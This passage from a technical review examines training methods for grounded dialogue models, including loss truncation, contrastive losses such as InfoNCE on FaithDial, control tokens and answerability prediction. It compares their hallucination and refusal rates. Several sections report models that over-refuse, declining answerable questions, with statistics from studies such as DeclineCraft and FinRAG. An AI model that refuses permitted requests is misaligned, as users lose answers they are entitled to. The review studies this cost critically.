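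The evidence for this argument is indirect. Li, Xu and colleagues (*Error Norm Truncation*, 2023) point out that a token can have high loss because it is wrong, because the model has had too little training, or because many other continuations would have been equally good. Instead of loss, they use the Euclidean distance between the model's predicted probabilities and a target that puts probability 1 on the reference token. This "error norm" also depends on how the model distributes probability among the other tokens. If the reference token has probability 0.05 and 95 other tokens have 0.01 each, the error norm is 0.95. If a single other token has the remaining 0.95, it is 1.34. The loss is 3.0 in both cases, but only the second counts as a likely error, because the model confidently predicts a different token.

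On the 300 Gigaword headlines, Li and colleagues found that the error norm separated invented from supported words better than loss did. They also trained translation models on clean data plus faulty examples in which the source text was left untranslated. When they added half as many faulty examples as clean ones, translation quality, measured in BLEU, was 28.6 with ordinary training, 29.4 with loss truncation and 32.4 with their method. When they added only a tenth as many, ordinary training scored 34.9, loss truncation 33.2 and their method 33.3, so truncation can lower translation quality when the data are mostly sound. Even in the 50% setting, faulty examples made up only a third of all the data, whereas they are the majority in Wizard of Wikipedia.

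The error norm could help or hurt refusals. If the model spreads its probability over many possible openings, an honest one stays in training. But if the model has learned from the wizards' habits to assign 95% probability to "Yes" as the first word of a reply to "Do you surf?", an honest "Unfortunately" looks like the kind of error the method removes.

Ji and colleagues reduce the weight of improbable tokens instead of skipping them. A reference token with probability p gets the weight p/(γ + (1 − γ)p), where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.91, and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.09. A rare refusal would still influence the model, though very little at first.

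Whether it helps to ignore improbable tokens seems to depend on what the model already knows. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues skipped tokens with a probability below 0.2 when they fine-tuned models on mathematics, a subject prominent in pretraining. One model's average score rose from 22.7 to 38.2. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training worked better for a kind of puzzle the models had never seen. Current models have usually been trained on many refusals before anyone fine-tunes them on a company's documents, so they may need the improbable examples less than GPT-2 did. A model that has not learned to decline would be more like the puzzle case.

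High-loss tokens can also be the ones that matter most. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that the highest-loss tokens in written-out reasoning are most often words that mark a change of direction, while routine calculation has low loss. A refusal changes direction in a similar way, from working towards an answer to stating that the source has none. Skipping individual high-loss tokens during training could remove the words that mark this change and keep the fluent text around them.

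A more direct solution is to stop using loss as a stand-in for error. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to check their own answers and excludes parts of the training text that contain hallucinations from the loss. It identifies those parts using known correct answers or the agreement of two judge models. In dialogue, a judge with access to the source could keep honest refusals and exclude unsupported claims such as "I love to surf", regardless of how probable either was. The judge would need a rule for claims of inability like the one in Naik and colleagues' grading prompt, or it would discard almost every refusal as unsupported.

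Dziri and colleagues object that deleting faulty replies from the dataset either breaks up a conversation or forces researchers to discard all of it. Skipping avoids this because a faulty reply can stay in the history that later replies build on. But those later replies may refer to a hidden cove that the wizard made up, and the model still learns to continue as if the cove existed.

Even with a perfect judge, truncation can only select from the replies people wrote. It doesn't directly penalise invented answers, and if no wizard ever declined a certain kind of question, skipping replies can't supply an example. Unsurprisingly, then, a model trained with loss truncation on the original conversations handled only 33.3% of FaithDial's unanswerable questions appropriately.

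## Contrastive losses and the FaithDial comparison

A contrastive loss shows a model bad replies marked as bad, which ordinary training and loss truncation never do. For each context, it compares one good reply with several bad ones, and the loss falls as the good reply's score rises above the others. Dziri and colleagues added a contrastive loss called InfoNCE to the ordinary training of a model on FaithDial, and that model handled 83.2% of their unanswerable questions appropriately. The edited data probably contributed more to this result than the loss did, but the published results don't show how much more.

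### One good reply against eight bad ones

InfoNCE works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents a text. Let **c** be the embedding of the context, which here includes both the conversation and the source. Let **x**₀ be the embedding of a faithful reply, and let **x**₁ to **x**ₖ be those of the bad replies, of which FaithDial has up to eight per context. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}_0}}{e^{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}_0} + e^{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}_1} + \cdots + e^{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}}$$

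The product **c** · **x** is a single number, the reply's score in that context. The denominator adds up the terms for the good reply and all the bad ones, so the fraction is the good reply's share of the total. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced InfoNCE and describes it as the usual loss for a multiple-choice question, where the fraction is the probability of picking the right option.

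Suppose the ferry passenger asks about her dog. The good reply, that the notice doesn't mention dogs, scores 2, and eight invented dog policies score 1 each. The good reply's share is e²/(e² + 8e), or about 0.25, and the loss is 1.37. If training lowers the eight bad scores to 0, the share rises to 0.48 and the loss falls to 0.73. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so a network that gave all nine replies the same score would have a loss of log 9, about 2.20, whether that score was 0 or 100.

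Each bad reply influences training in proportion to its share, so obviously bad replies are nearly useless. If one tempting invented policy scores 2 and the other seven score 0, the tempting one has a share of 0.34 and the others have 0.05 each, so training pushes it down about seven times as hard as each of the others.

InfoNCE changes weights that the embeddings share with the part of the network that generates text, so it doesn't directly lower the probability of the words "Yes, dogs travel free". Meanwhile, the ordinary loss still raises the probability of the reference replies. Better scores may not lead to better replies, so the method has to be judged by the replies the model generates.

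### Where the bad replies come from

To make bad replies, Dziri and colleagues changed the meaning of each source sentence by swapping its verbs or entities, such as names, places and dates. They gave the altered sentence and the conversation to a model already fine-tuned on Wizard of Wikipedia, which wrote a reply that the original source was unlikely to support. The technique comes from *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021), which introduced the BEGIN labels and replaced up to two entities with others of the same type from other conversations. *CONFIT* (2021), an earlier contrastive method for summarising dialogues, shuffled the nouns or verbs in the reference summary itself.

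The wizards' original replies also served as bad examples wherever annotators had labelled them as hallucinations, and these are probably the ones that matter for refusals. If the ferry notice's rule about bicycles were changed to a rule about scooters, the resulting bad reply would most likely mention scooters. The model would learn to copy the notice accurately, which is useful but does little to teach it to decline a question about dogs. "I absolutely love to surf" is the mistake it needs to avoid when someone asks "Do you surf?" But each context has only one such original reply among up to eight bad ones.

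None of these methods is designed to produce false refusals. The 2018 paper shows that, after ideal training, a reply's score reflects how much more common it is in its context than in the pool of bad examples. By the same reasoning, a reply in FaithDial scores high if the edited wizard would often give it and the hallucinating model seldom would, as with an honest refusal of an unanswerable question. But the wizard and the model both rarely refuse a question the source does answer, so the contrastive loss has almost no effect on such refusals. Only the ordinary loss discourages them, by raising the probability of the correct answer.

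The bad replies also differ from the good ones in ways unrelated to faithfulness. Crowdworkers who were not allowed to copy from the source wrote most of the good ones, while a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, where copying is common, wrote many of the bad ones. The network could therefore lower its loss partly by learning to recognise copied or machine-written text.

Dziri and colleagues say they did not use InfoNCE on Wizard of Wikipedia alone because positive examples are not available there. However, they found 20.9% of the wizards' replies faithful, so some positive examples do exist. They could have run a smaller experiment on those turns, but it would have left out nearly all the turns that call for a refusal, because the wizards usually made something up instead.

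### 83.2% against 33.3%

Dziri and colleagues tested two versions of T5, a language model from Google, on 200 unanswerable questions. Annotators judged 83.2% of replies appropriate for the version trained on FaithDial with InfoNCE, compared with 33.3% for the version trained on the unedited Wizard of Wikipedia with loss truncation.

In one published example, the seeker asks whether the wizard likes medical science or has considered becoming a paramedic, and the source describes what paramedics do. The truncation model claims to be a nurse who finds hospital work tiring. The InfoNCE model replies that a bot can't be a paramedic, then explains that paramedics provide care outside hospitals, for instance in ambulances.

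That is a much better reply, but it is one of the easier kinds. Personal questions prompted 30% of the refusals in the linguist's FaithDial sample and requests for opinions another 20%, and a remark about being a bot is often enough to answer either. If the 200 test questions have the same mix, a model that got all the personal and opinion questions right would need only 66% on factual questions to reach 83.2%. A breakdown by type of question would have shown whether that happened.

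The comparison also changes two things at once, the data and the objective. To see which matters more, one would want results for both objectives on both datasets. For refusals, there are only the two. But three people also rated 200 replies from each of eight models on the FaithDial test set for hallucination, and those ratings fill in most of the grid:

| How T5 was trained | Hallucination, trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | Hallucination, trained on FaithDial | Appropriate replies to unanswerable questions |
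|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 55.8% | 23.2% | not reported |
| Control tokens | 44.2% | 20.8% | not reported |
| Loss truncation | 42.5% | 24.2% | 33.3% (Wizard of Wikipedia only) |
| InfoNCE | not run | 19.9% | 83.2% (FaithDial only) |

With the ordinary loss, switching to the edited data cut hallucination by 32.6 points, and adding InfoNCE when training on the edited data cut it by another 3.3. The two models in the refusal test differ by 22.6 points, with hallucination rates of 42.5% and 19.9%. Switching to the edited data while keeping loss truncation would account for 18.3 of those points, and then changing the objective would account for the other 4.3.

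Loss truncation lowered hallucination by 13.3 points on Wizard of Wikipedia, more than one might expect given that most of the replies there are faulty. On FaithDial, hallucination was one point higher than with ordinary training, presumably because few faulty replies remained to skip.

The gain from InfoNCE is small enough to be uncertain. With 200 replies per model, the margin of error on such a difference is about eight points. Dziri and colleagues mark the gain as statistically significant, and a test that compares replies to the same contexts can detect smaller differences than this rough estimate suggests. But they also mark the 0.9-point gap between InfoNCE and control tokens as significant, and that gap is only about five verdicts in 600. It is hard to see how it could be significant when the two models write such different replies. Training on Wizard of Wikipedia first and FaithDial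 second achieved most of the same improvement without a contrastive loss, bringing hallucination down to 20.9%.

InfoNCE has a clearer advantage in how the replies read. On four-point scales, raters gave its replies 2.92 for using the source in a novel way, compared with 2.43 for ordinary training on FaithDial. The scores were 2.60 and 2.33 for engaging the seeker, and 3.79 and 3.63 for cooperativeness. These differences would fit a model that had learned to avoid copying text as well as inventing facts.

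### What the ratings imply for refusals

If refusals followed the same pattern as hallucination in general, most of the rise from 33.3% to 83.2% would come from the data. There is good reason to expect this, because refusals make up roughly 15% of the edited wizard's replies but were rare in the original conversations.

InfoNCE could still matter more for refusals than for other replies, because it uses the original wizard's invented replies as negative examples at exactly the turns where the edited wizard declines. If its entire 3.3-point advantage came from the 15% of turns that need a refusal, the advantage on those turns would be 22 points, and T5 with ordinary training on FaithDial would score about 61% on the refusal test. It would score about 80% if the advantage were spread evenly over all turns. Both estimates assume that an inappropriate reply is usually a hallucinated one. Even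 on the lower estimate, more than half of the gain over the truncation model would come from the data, but the margin of error makes the true range wider than 61% to 80%.

The published test shows that the combination of edited data and InfoNCE works far better on unanswerable questions than an attempt to repair the old data. It doesn't separate the effect of InfoNCE from that of the data, so it is very little help to a developer deciding whether to spend effort on a contrastive loss. Dziri and colleagues had already trained T5 on FaithDial with the ordinary loss and with loss truncation. They could have separated the two effects by running both models on the same 200 questions, which would have required only another 1,200 verdicts from annotators.

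### A critic with the same training data

The automatic scores favour InfoNCE more strongly. Dziri and colleagues trained a classifier, called a critic, to decide whether a reply is faithful to its source. Its training data included 14,000 original wizard replies labelled as hallucinations and 20,000 faithful replies, mostly edited ones from FaithDial. It classified 86.5% of held-out examples correctly. A classifier trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other, classified 81.6% of the same examples correctly without training on any of these dialogues.

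The critic agrees fairly well with the raters about models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and badly about models trained on FaithDial:

| Version of T5 | Hallucination according to the critic | Hallucination according to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, ordinary loss | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, loss truncation | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| FaithDial, ordinary loss | 4.3% | 23.2% |
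| FaithDial, loss truncation | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| FaithDial, control tokens | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| FaithDial, InfoNCE | 1.4% | 19.9% |

InfoNCE removes two thirds of the remaining hallucinations by the critic's count, but about one in seven by the human raters' count. The control-token model also comes last of the four FaithDial versions in the critic's scores, but second in the human ratings.

A likely reason is that the critic has partly learned to recognise FaithDial's style. Its bad examples all come from the original wizards, and most of its good ones come from the crowdworkers who edited the wizards' replies. Phrases such as "did you know" and "I'm just a bot" are therefore signs of a good reply, whatever follows them, and a model fine-tuned on FaithDial produces the same phrases. InfoNCE also trains the model on much the same contrast between edited and original replies that the critic learned,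 so it has an advantage on this metric in particular.

This matters for refusals because the critic should accept an honest "I'm a bot", which a strict entailment check would reject. But because nothing in its training data would teach it that a refusal can be false, it may also accept "I'm a bot" when it precedes an invented fact or replies to a question the source answers.

The critic has since become even less useful for comparing models trained on FaithDial. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained on instructions, on FaithDial in the ordinary way. The critic flagged 0.3% of its replies, and their method lowered that to 0.1%. The raters' figures for T5 suggest that the true rate is many times higher.

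### Why control tokens suit refusals badly

A control token tells the model what kind of reply to write. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, developed the version that FaithDial's comparison calls CTRL. During training, software measures three properties of each reference reply and puts a matching token for each at the start of the input:

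- whether the reply contains first-person words such as "I" or "my";
- whether a high, medium or low share of its words also appear in the source;
- whether a classifier judges that the source entails it.

When the trained model is in use, the software always sets the tokens to "no first person", "high overlap" and "entailed". This lets the model train on all the data without imitating the worst of it. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 44% of the training replies used the first person and the classifier judged only 23% to be entailed, so keeping only the entailed replies would have discarded more than three quarters of them.

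The method did very well on these measures. On familiar topics, the share of T5's replies that the classifier judged entailed rose from 45.1% to 89.0%, and the share without a first-person word rose from 51.1% to 99.7%. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that a model steered by three measures will do well on them, so they rely more on human raters, who also found the replies generally more objective and faithful. The tokens also reinforce each other. In a separate test, the "no first person" token alone raised the entailed share from 44.4% to 65.1%, because so much of what the wizards made up was about themselves.

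But all three tokens discourage refusals. "I am a bot so I can't be a paramedic" uses the first person, contains words that are not in the source, and follows from nothing in it. An impersonal version such as "The notice doesn't mention dogs" avoids only the first problem. Rashkin and colleagues also tried generating up to ten replies until one had all three properties, and an honest refusal would fail that filter every time. This happens because they chose a task that assumes someone has already picked a suitable piece of evidence for each reply, so the model always has something from the source to say.

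Human ratings are consistent with this. With control tokens, cooperativeness fell from 2.97 to 1.97 for T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and from 3.63 to 2.55 for T5 trained on FaithDial. A model that recites a definition of surfing when asked if it surfs would likewise be rated faithful but uncooperative. The ratings for novel use of the source are less trustworthy, because one control-token model averages 0.92 on a scale that is supposed to start at 1. Dziri and colleagues did not report how the control-token models handled the 200 unanswerable questions, although they had one trained on each dataset.

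Daheim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared methods on Wizard of Wikipedia using the same model and the same bad examples. They dropped the first-person token and kept the other two. Three annotators judged 85.5% of the replies fully attributable to the source, up from 72.3%, but cooperativeness fell from 1.74 to 1.58 on a three-point scale.

Their own method fine-tunes a copy of the model on hallucinated replies until it is worse, works out how its weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original model. It subtracts more from the weights that matter most to hallucinating and less from those that matter most to normal conversation. Combined with control tokens, the method raised attributable replies to 96.8% and lowered cooperativeness to 1.50. They define an attributable reply as one that contains nothing unsupported by the source. If the annotators applied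 that definition strictly, they would have counted refusals as unattributable, so a model that scores 96.8% can hardly ever decline a question. The best score in this comparison may therefore belong to a model that is particularly bad at refusing.

### Conversations from other datasets

T5 might have learned from FaithDial only to imitate that dataset's wizard, in which case the benefit might disappear on other conversations. Dziri and colleagues tested this on TopicalChat, whose sources include news articles and Reddit posts, and on CMU-DoG, the film conversations Lu and colleagues used to make their unanswerable items. They compared T5 trained on FaithDial with T5 trained on each dataset's own conversations, using the ordinary loss throughout.

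On TopicalChat, raters found hallucinations in 41.0% of the replies from the FaithDial model and 71.4% of those from the model trained on TopicalChat. On CMU-DoG, where the conversations are about films, the corresponding figures were 48.4% and 68.4%. The FaithDial model was not trained on either dataset, so the benefit of the edited data carries over to other kinds of conversation. However, it still hallucinated in nearly half of its replies on CMU-DoG, and it was less cooperative than the models trained on the matching data (3.07 against 3.53 on TopicalChat). This comparison involved no contrastive loss, so the improvement is further evidence that the edited data reduce hallucination on their own.

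One reply from this experiment is a more convincing refusal than the paramedic example. The other speaker mentions that a locker room at the University of Iowa is pink and wonders why. The source confirms that the visiting football team's locker room there is pink, but gives no reason. The TopicalChat model responds with a guess that the visitors are scared of it. The FaithDial model replies that it doesn't know, then brings up a record football score from 1916, which is in the source. Saying that it was a bot would not have helped, because the question is about a fact and the source comes close to answering it. However, this is a single example that the researchers chose to print, and they did not count refusals on either dataset.

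### MixCL and the contrast between spans

InfoNCE gives a whole reply one score, even if only three words in it are wrong. *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proposes MixCL, a method that contrasts shorter stretches of text, or spans. The model answers from what it learned in training, without being given a source. In a pilot study, three experts examined 200 replies from BART, a language model of about 400 million parameters, on Wizard of Wikipedia. They found false statements in 24% and irrelevant material in 27%.

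For each context, MixCL takes a correct piece of knowledge and looks for a wrong one that could confuse the model, either by searching Wikipedia for similar but irrelevant text or by letting the model generate its own mistakes. It then moves a span from the wrong text into the right one. A sentence saying that the footballer Thierry Henry was born and raised in Paris becomes one saying that he was born and raised in "Montreal, Quebec, Canada". If φⱼ is 1 for a token from the correct text and 0 for one from the wrong text, and pⱼ is the probability the model gives that token, the loss is

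$$\ell_{\text{mix}} = -\sum_{j} \left[\phi_j \log p_j + (1-\phi_j)\log(1-p_j)\right]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the model for assigning probability to the wrong tokens. If the model gives "Montreal" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is −log(1 − 0.6), or 0.92. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.11. Unlike InfoNCE, this penalty acts directly on the probabilities of the words the model will write.

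The loss also penalises some tokens for the wrong reason. Once "Montreal" is in the text, "Quebec" is very likely to follow. A model that gives "Quebec" a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of 2.3, more than for the actual mistake, although the high probability only reflects the fact that Montreal is in Quebec.

Even so, the method seems to help. On topics that occurred in training, raters who checked facts with Google judged 89% of MixCL's replies correct, compared with 76% for BART. The difference was smaller on new topics, 87% against 82%, and the test used only 100 examples for each kind of topic. Removing the contrastive loss lowered the score for word overlap between replies and the correct piece of knowledge from 22.3 to 19.1 on familiar topics. Keeping the loss but choosing the wrong texts at random lowered it to 20.8, so nearly half of the benefit came from choosing confusing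 ones.

We can learn little about refusals from these results. The raters judged 95% to 98% of the human wizards' replies correct, whereas Dziri and colleagues found hallucinations in 71.4% of them. The figures are compatible because Sun and colleagues asked whether a reply was true, not whether a source supported it, and a Google search can't refute a personal claim such as loving surfing. MixCL also always contrasts a right fact with a wrong one. It has no examples in which the right response is to give no fact, so it would at best replace a wrong answer with a better guess.

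A loss that contrasts spans might still suit refusals that go on to make an unsupported claim, such as "The notice doesn't mention dogs. They travel free on the car deck." It could reward the first sentence and penalise the second, while InfoNCE would have to treat the whole reply as bad. Sun and colleagues did not try anything like this.

### Contrastive training since FaithDial

Few later studies of contrastive training test refusals directly, and some train models to answer rather than refuse. *Improving the Robustness of Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue via Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) trains models that answer from a list of facts about films, music or travel. The aim is for a model to cope with misspelt questions and missing facts, so the training contrasts whole inputs instead of replies. A paraphrased conversation should get nearly the same embedding as the original,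 and one with different names should get a different embedding.

Two details of this design matter for refusals. To imitate incomplete knowledge, Wang and colleagues randomly remove up to 15% of the facts from some inputs but keep the same reference reply. If the reply needs a missing fact, the model learns to state it anyway. Also, when they swap a name in the conversation, they swap it in the list of facts too, so the model can't spot the altered input by a mismatch between the two. A model needs to notice that kind of mismatch to recognise an unanswerable question.

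Their scoring method rewards the same habit. After deleting 30% of the entities in the knowledge, they still scored each reply by the words it shared with the original reference. Their model scored 37.4, and the same kind of model without contrastive training scored 32.9. An honest reply such as "that isn't in my list" would have scored close to zero.

A contrastive loss for refusals would need the reverse. One could take a question with its answer, remove the fact from the source, and treat the refusal as the good reply and the old answer as the bad one. Restoring the fact would swap these roles, so the loss would also penalise false refusals. Such examples would take little work to make, since Daheim and colleagues found that pairing replies with randomly chosen sources worked about as well for producing hallucinated examples as using human labels.

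The closest published method is a baseline in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026). For answerable questions, its training pairs have a correct answer as the preferred response and "I don't know" as the rejected one. For unanswerable questions, "I don't know" is preferred and an incorrect answer is rejected. The rejected responses therefore cover both mistakes, refusing an answerable question and answering an unanswerable one, which FaithDial's negatives never did. But the paper is about whether a model can be honest about what it learned in pretraining, and the refusal is a fixed phrase that doesn't have to continue a conversation.

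Other studies measure refusals directly but use ordinary fine-tuning. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), one model trained to decline refused 21.8% of the questions it should have refused when it had no passages to read, up from 4.4%, but its rate of unnecessary refusals rose from zero to 10.5%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the data from that of the training objective, because it varies the fine-tuning data. On questions with false premises or made-up concepts, the Recall Rewrite version refused a much larger share of the unanswerable ones than the other versions did. It also refused most often in a separate test of factual accuracy, so some of that gain may come from a greater readiness to refuse any question.

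## Predicting answerability first, and the cost of false refusals

Adding refusals to the training data can make a model refuse questions it could have answered. Lu and colleagues attribute this to stock opening phrases. If many reference replies begin with "I do not know", maximum-likelihood training makes "do" a likely word after "I" in every context, even where a person would have written "I loved the ending".

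Suppose every refusal and a tenth of all other replies begin with "I". A model that gives a question an 80% chance of being answerable will begin with "I" 28% of the time (0.2 for refusals plus 0.8 × 0.1 for answers). Once the model has picked "I", the chance of a refusal rises from 20% to 71% (0.2/0.28). Across many attempts, the model will refuse this question 20% of the time, even though it rates the question as probably answerable every time.

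### A token before the first word

Lu and colleagues make the model settle whether a question is answerable before it starts the reply. They use a control token a with two values, "answerable" and "unanswerable", and split the probability into two factors:

$$p(a, y \mid H, K) = p(a \mid H, K)\; p(y \mid a, H, K)$$

The first factor covers recognition and the second covers wording. The control tokens in FaithDial's comparison were fixed when the model was in use, which pushed it away from refusals. Here the token depends on the question, so it can also steer the model towards a refusal.

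In one version, a separate RoBERTa-base classifier reads the source and the conversation and supplies the token. In the other, the generator produces the token itself. Its training examples contain the source, the conversation, the correct token and the reply, in that order, so it learns to write the token before the reply. The best variant always takes the more probable token and samples only the reply. In the example above, it would choose "answerable" every time, which would remove most of the 20% of refusals that came from sampling.

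### False refusals on film conversations

The test set has 18,921 of the film conversations described earlier, about half with their original source and half with a swapped one. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, and the percentages below are approximations calculated from their counts.

| Version | Refusals of answerable items | Refusals of unanswerable items |
|---|---|---|
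| No token | 3,957 (41.8%) | 7,767 (82.1%) |
| Token from classifier | 2,640 (27.9%) | 8,945 (94.6%) |
| Token from generator, sampled | 877 (9.3%) | 8,699 (92.0%) |
| Token from generator, most probable | 744 (7.9%) | 8,719 (92.2%) |

The model without a token is worse than the others on both counts. The classifier version catches the most unanswerable items but refuses more than a quarter of the answerable ones. Compared with it, the best generator version makes 1,896 fewer false refusals but misses 226 more unanswerable items, or about eight fewer false refusals for each additional miss.

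The high rate of false refusals comes largely from the researchers' choice of classifier. RoBERTa-base, the one they chose, wrongly labelled 28.1% of answerable items unanswerable, and the generator refused answerable items at almost exactly the same rate. BERT-base, which they also tried, had nearly the same overall accuracy (83.2% against 82.8%) but mislabelled only 17.0% of answerable items, and 16.5% of unanswerable ones. Using it would probably have cut false refusals by about ten percentage points but increased invented answers.

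Even so, the generator's own token was wrong on only 7.7% of answerable and 8.8% of unanswerable items, beating BERT-base on both. The reason is less clear. The researchers credit the language understanding of pretrained generators, but they also trained the classifiers with a learning rate (the size of each training step) a hundred times smaller than the generator's, so better-tuned classifiers might have closed some of the gap. Some of the "false" refusals may also be justified, because many of the original film replies had no support in their source.

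In the human evaluation, three annotators compared replies to 100 answerable items. They found the best version's reply more appropriate in 71% of comparisons with the model without a token and 57% of comparisons with the classifier version. The sample included no unanswerable items, so a model can score better by refusing less and loses nothing for the extra unanswerable items it misses. The evaluation also does not show whether the refusals are good.

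### Unanswerable examples that are too easy

A model can learn to predict "unanswerable" from a cue that will be missing when it is deployed. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) describes a T5 model trained on questions paired with random pieces of text. The model abstained almost perfectly when the text was random, but on only 1.1% of unanswerable questions when the text was related to the question. It had apparently learned to detect whether the text was off-topic. Training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, whose paragraphs are on topic, generalized well to the related texts.

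Swapped film sources are somewhere between these two extremes, since the text is still about films. The 92% in the table could therefore be much too high for a question about dogs on a ferry, where the ferry notice is the right source but doesn't contain the answer.

### An answerability term in the loss

Another way to teach recognition is to add a term for it to the loss. Apel, Braude and colleagues (2023), in *MeeQA*, collected about 48,000 question-answer pairs from 422 meeting transcripts. The model has to find the answer in what people said next, and 23.6% of the pairs have none. Let A be 1 if the question has an answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let  be the model's estimate of the probability that it does. The loss for one question is

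$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \beta\,\hat{A}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}} + \gamma\,A\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}}$$

The first term penalises wrong estimates of answerability. The second and third penalise the model for marking the wrong stretch of text. If the question has no answer, the third term is zero and the second shrinks as the estimated answerability falls. In use, the model declines only if both the estimated answerability and the probability of its best stretch of text are below set thresholds.

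The table shows F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, on the test set. For unanswered questions, F1 is the percentage the model declined.

| Model | Answered questions | Unanswered questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.5 → 74.4 | 76.1 → 76.9 | 74.7 → 74.7 |
| DeBERTa | 75.9 → 74.3 | 76.0 → 80.9 | 75.9 → 75.2 |
| ALBERT | 75.0 → 74.1 | 81.5 → 84.4 | 75.9 → 75.5 |

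All three models got better at unanswered questions and slightly worse at answered ones. Overall F1 on the test set didn't rise for any of them, though Apel and colleagues describe the overall results as superior. Exact matches rose for two of the models.

The second term may cause false refusals. For a question that has an answer, the parts of the loss that depend on Â are −α log Â + βÂ·L_span. If training adjusts Â through both parts, their sum is lowest at Â = α/(β·L_span) whenever that value is below 1. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, which the researchers tried, a span loss of 4 gives an Â of 0.58, below the threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 that they used. The loss thus favors a lower Â for hard questions, even those labeled answerable in training.

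### How many unanswerable examples to train on

A simpler adjustment is to change the share of unanswerable questions in the training data. In theory, this works like moving a threshold. If the share rises from 10% to 30%, the odds that a random training question is unanswerable rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.9. A well-trained model will raise its odds for every question by the same factor, so a question it gave a 25% chance of being unanswerable now gets 56%. The model would refuse more answerable and unanswerable questions without getting better at telling them apart.

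When such examples are very scarce, though, adding some does improve recognition. In *Multi-Type Conversational Question-Answer Generation with Closed-ended and Unanswerable Questions*, Hwang, Kim and Lee (2022) found that a model trained on CoQA, which has very few unanswerable questions, scored 0.0 on them. They also trained a classifier to detect whether a question was answerable. Trained on CoQA alone, it found 49.0% of unanswerable questions and 99.6% of answerable ones. When they first trained it on a larger set of single questions paired with sentences, the figures were 76.8% and 98.6%. The extra training gained 27.8 points on unanswerable questions and lost one point on answerable ones, which is far better than moving a threshold usually achieves.

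A related problem arises in booking systems, which have to track what the user has asked for, such as a hotel's price range, and record "none" for anything the user hasn't mentioned. In *Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking via Cross-Task Transfer*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a model for this task on ordinary reading-comprehension questions. They made some of the questions unanswerable, mostly by pairing a question with another passage and occasionally by cutting the passage off before the answer. When they left out the unanswerable questions, the average share of turns in which the model got every detail right fell from 35.8% to 23.7%.

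Accuracy was highest when the probability of making a question unanswerable was 0.3 or 0.6. With too few unanswerable examples, the model filled in details the user hadn't given, and with too many, it overused "none". At the chosen setting of 0.3, 37.5% of its errors were invented details and 42.3% were missed details. Telling the model which details were missing would have raised accuracy to 56.1%, so most of its mistakes came from misjudging which details were missing rather than finding the wrong value.

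*ChatQA* (2024) reports a similar test on a conversational model with 70 billion parameters. The figures below are averages of its results on QuAC and DoQA, a set of conversations about forum posts.

| Unanswerable training examples | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.8% | 84.0% |
| 1,500 | 73.2% | 81.3% |
| 2,000 | 72.8% | 81.4% |
| 2,500 | 70.2% | 81.6% |

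Going from 1,000 to 1,500 examples raised correct refusals by 3.4 points and false refusals by 2.7 points. Adding more examples didn't help, though the differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The quality of the examples had a larger effect. With synthetic conversations from GPT-3.5 in place of the human-written ones, the model declined only 50.2% of unanswerable questions, while answering 89.4% of the answerable ones.

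The order of training can matter as much as the share of unanswerable examples, so a recommended percentage means little without the rest of the training recipe. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering model for banks. The researchers varied the proportion of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30% and settled on 22%, because above 26% the model refused too many answerable questions. By their counts, the final data contain 17,795 unanswerable examples out of 98,648, which is 18% of the total and 22% of the number of other examples. All of them come in the second of two training stages, where they make up 46% of the data. When the researchers mixed all the data into a single stage, the model refused 46.5% of test questions, compared with 13.2% for two stages.

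Only 56% of the two-stage model's refusals in this comparison were correct, although Katerenchuk and colleagues call their model's refusals calibrated. On 258 test questions, that works out to about 34 refusals, 15 of them false. The researchers don't report how many of the questions were unanswerable, so one can't tell how many the model should have refused.

More aggressive refusal training causes more false refusals. *DeclineCraft* tests three models fine-tuned to abstain, using questions about the game Minecraft. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Some of those refusals were reasonable because the search failed to fetch the intended passage for 9% of answerable questions, but that is far too few to explain the rest. None of the three models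 clearly achieved a better trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones than other models did without such training.

### Thresholds before generation

A system can also decide to decline before the language model writes anything. Lajewska and Balog's detector, described earlier, could be used this way because it scores the retrieved passages and applies a threshold. *EidosDoc* (Lin, Luo and Tang, 2026) takes a similar approach to documents that contain tables and charts. A small model scores each retrieved fragment from 0 to 1. If the top three scores average below 0.4, the system's strict mode replies "Not enough information" without calling the language model, which also saves money. The relaxed mode passes the fragments to the language model with an instruction to decline if they are insufficient.

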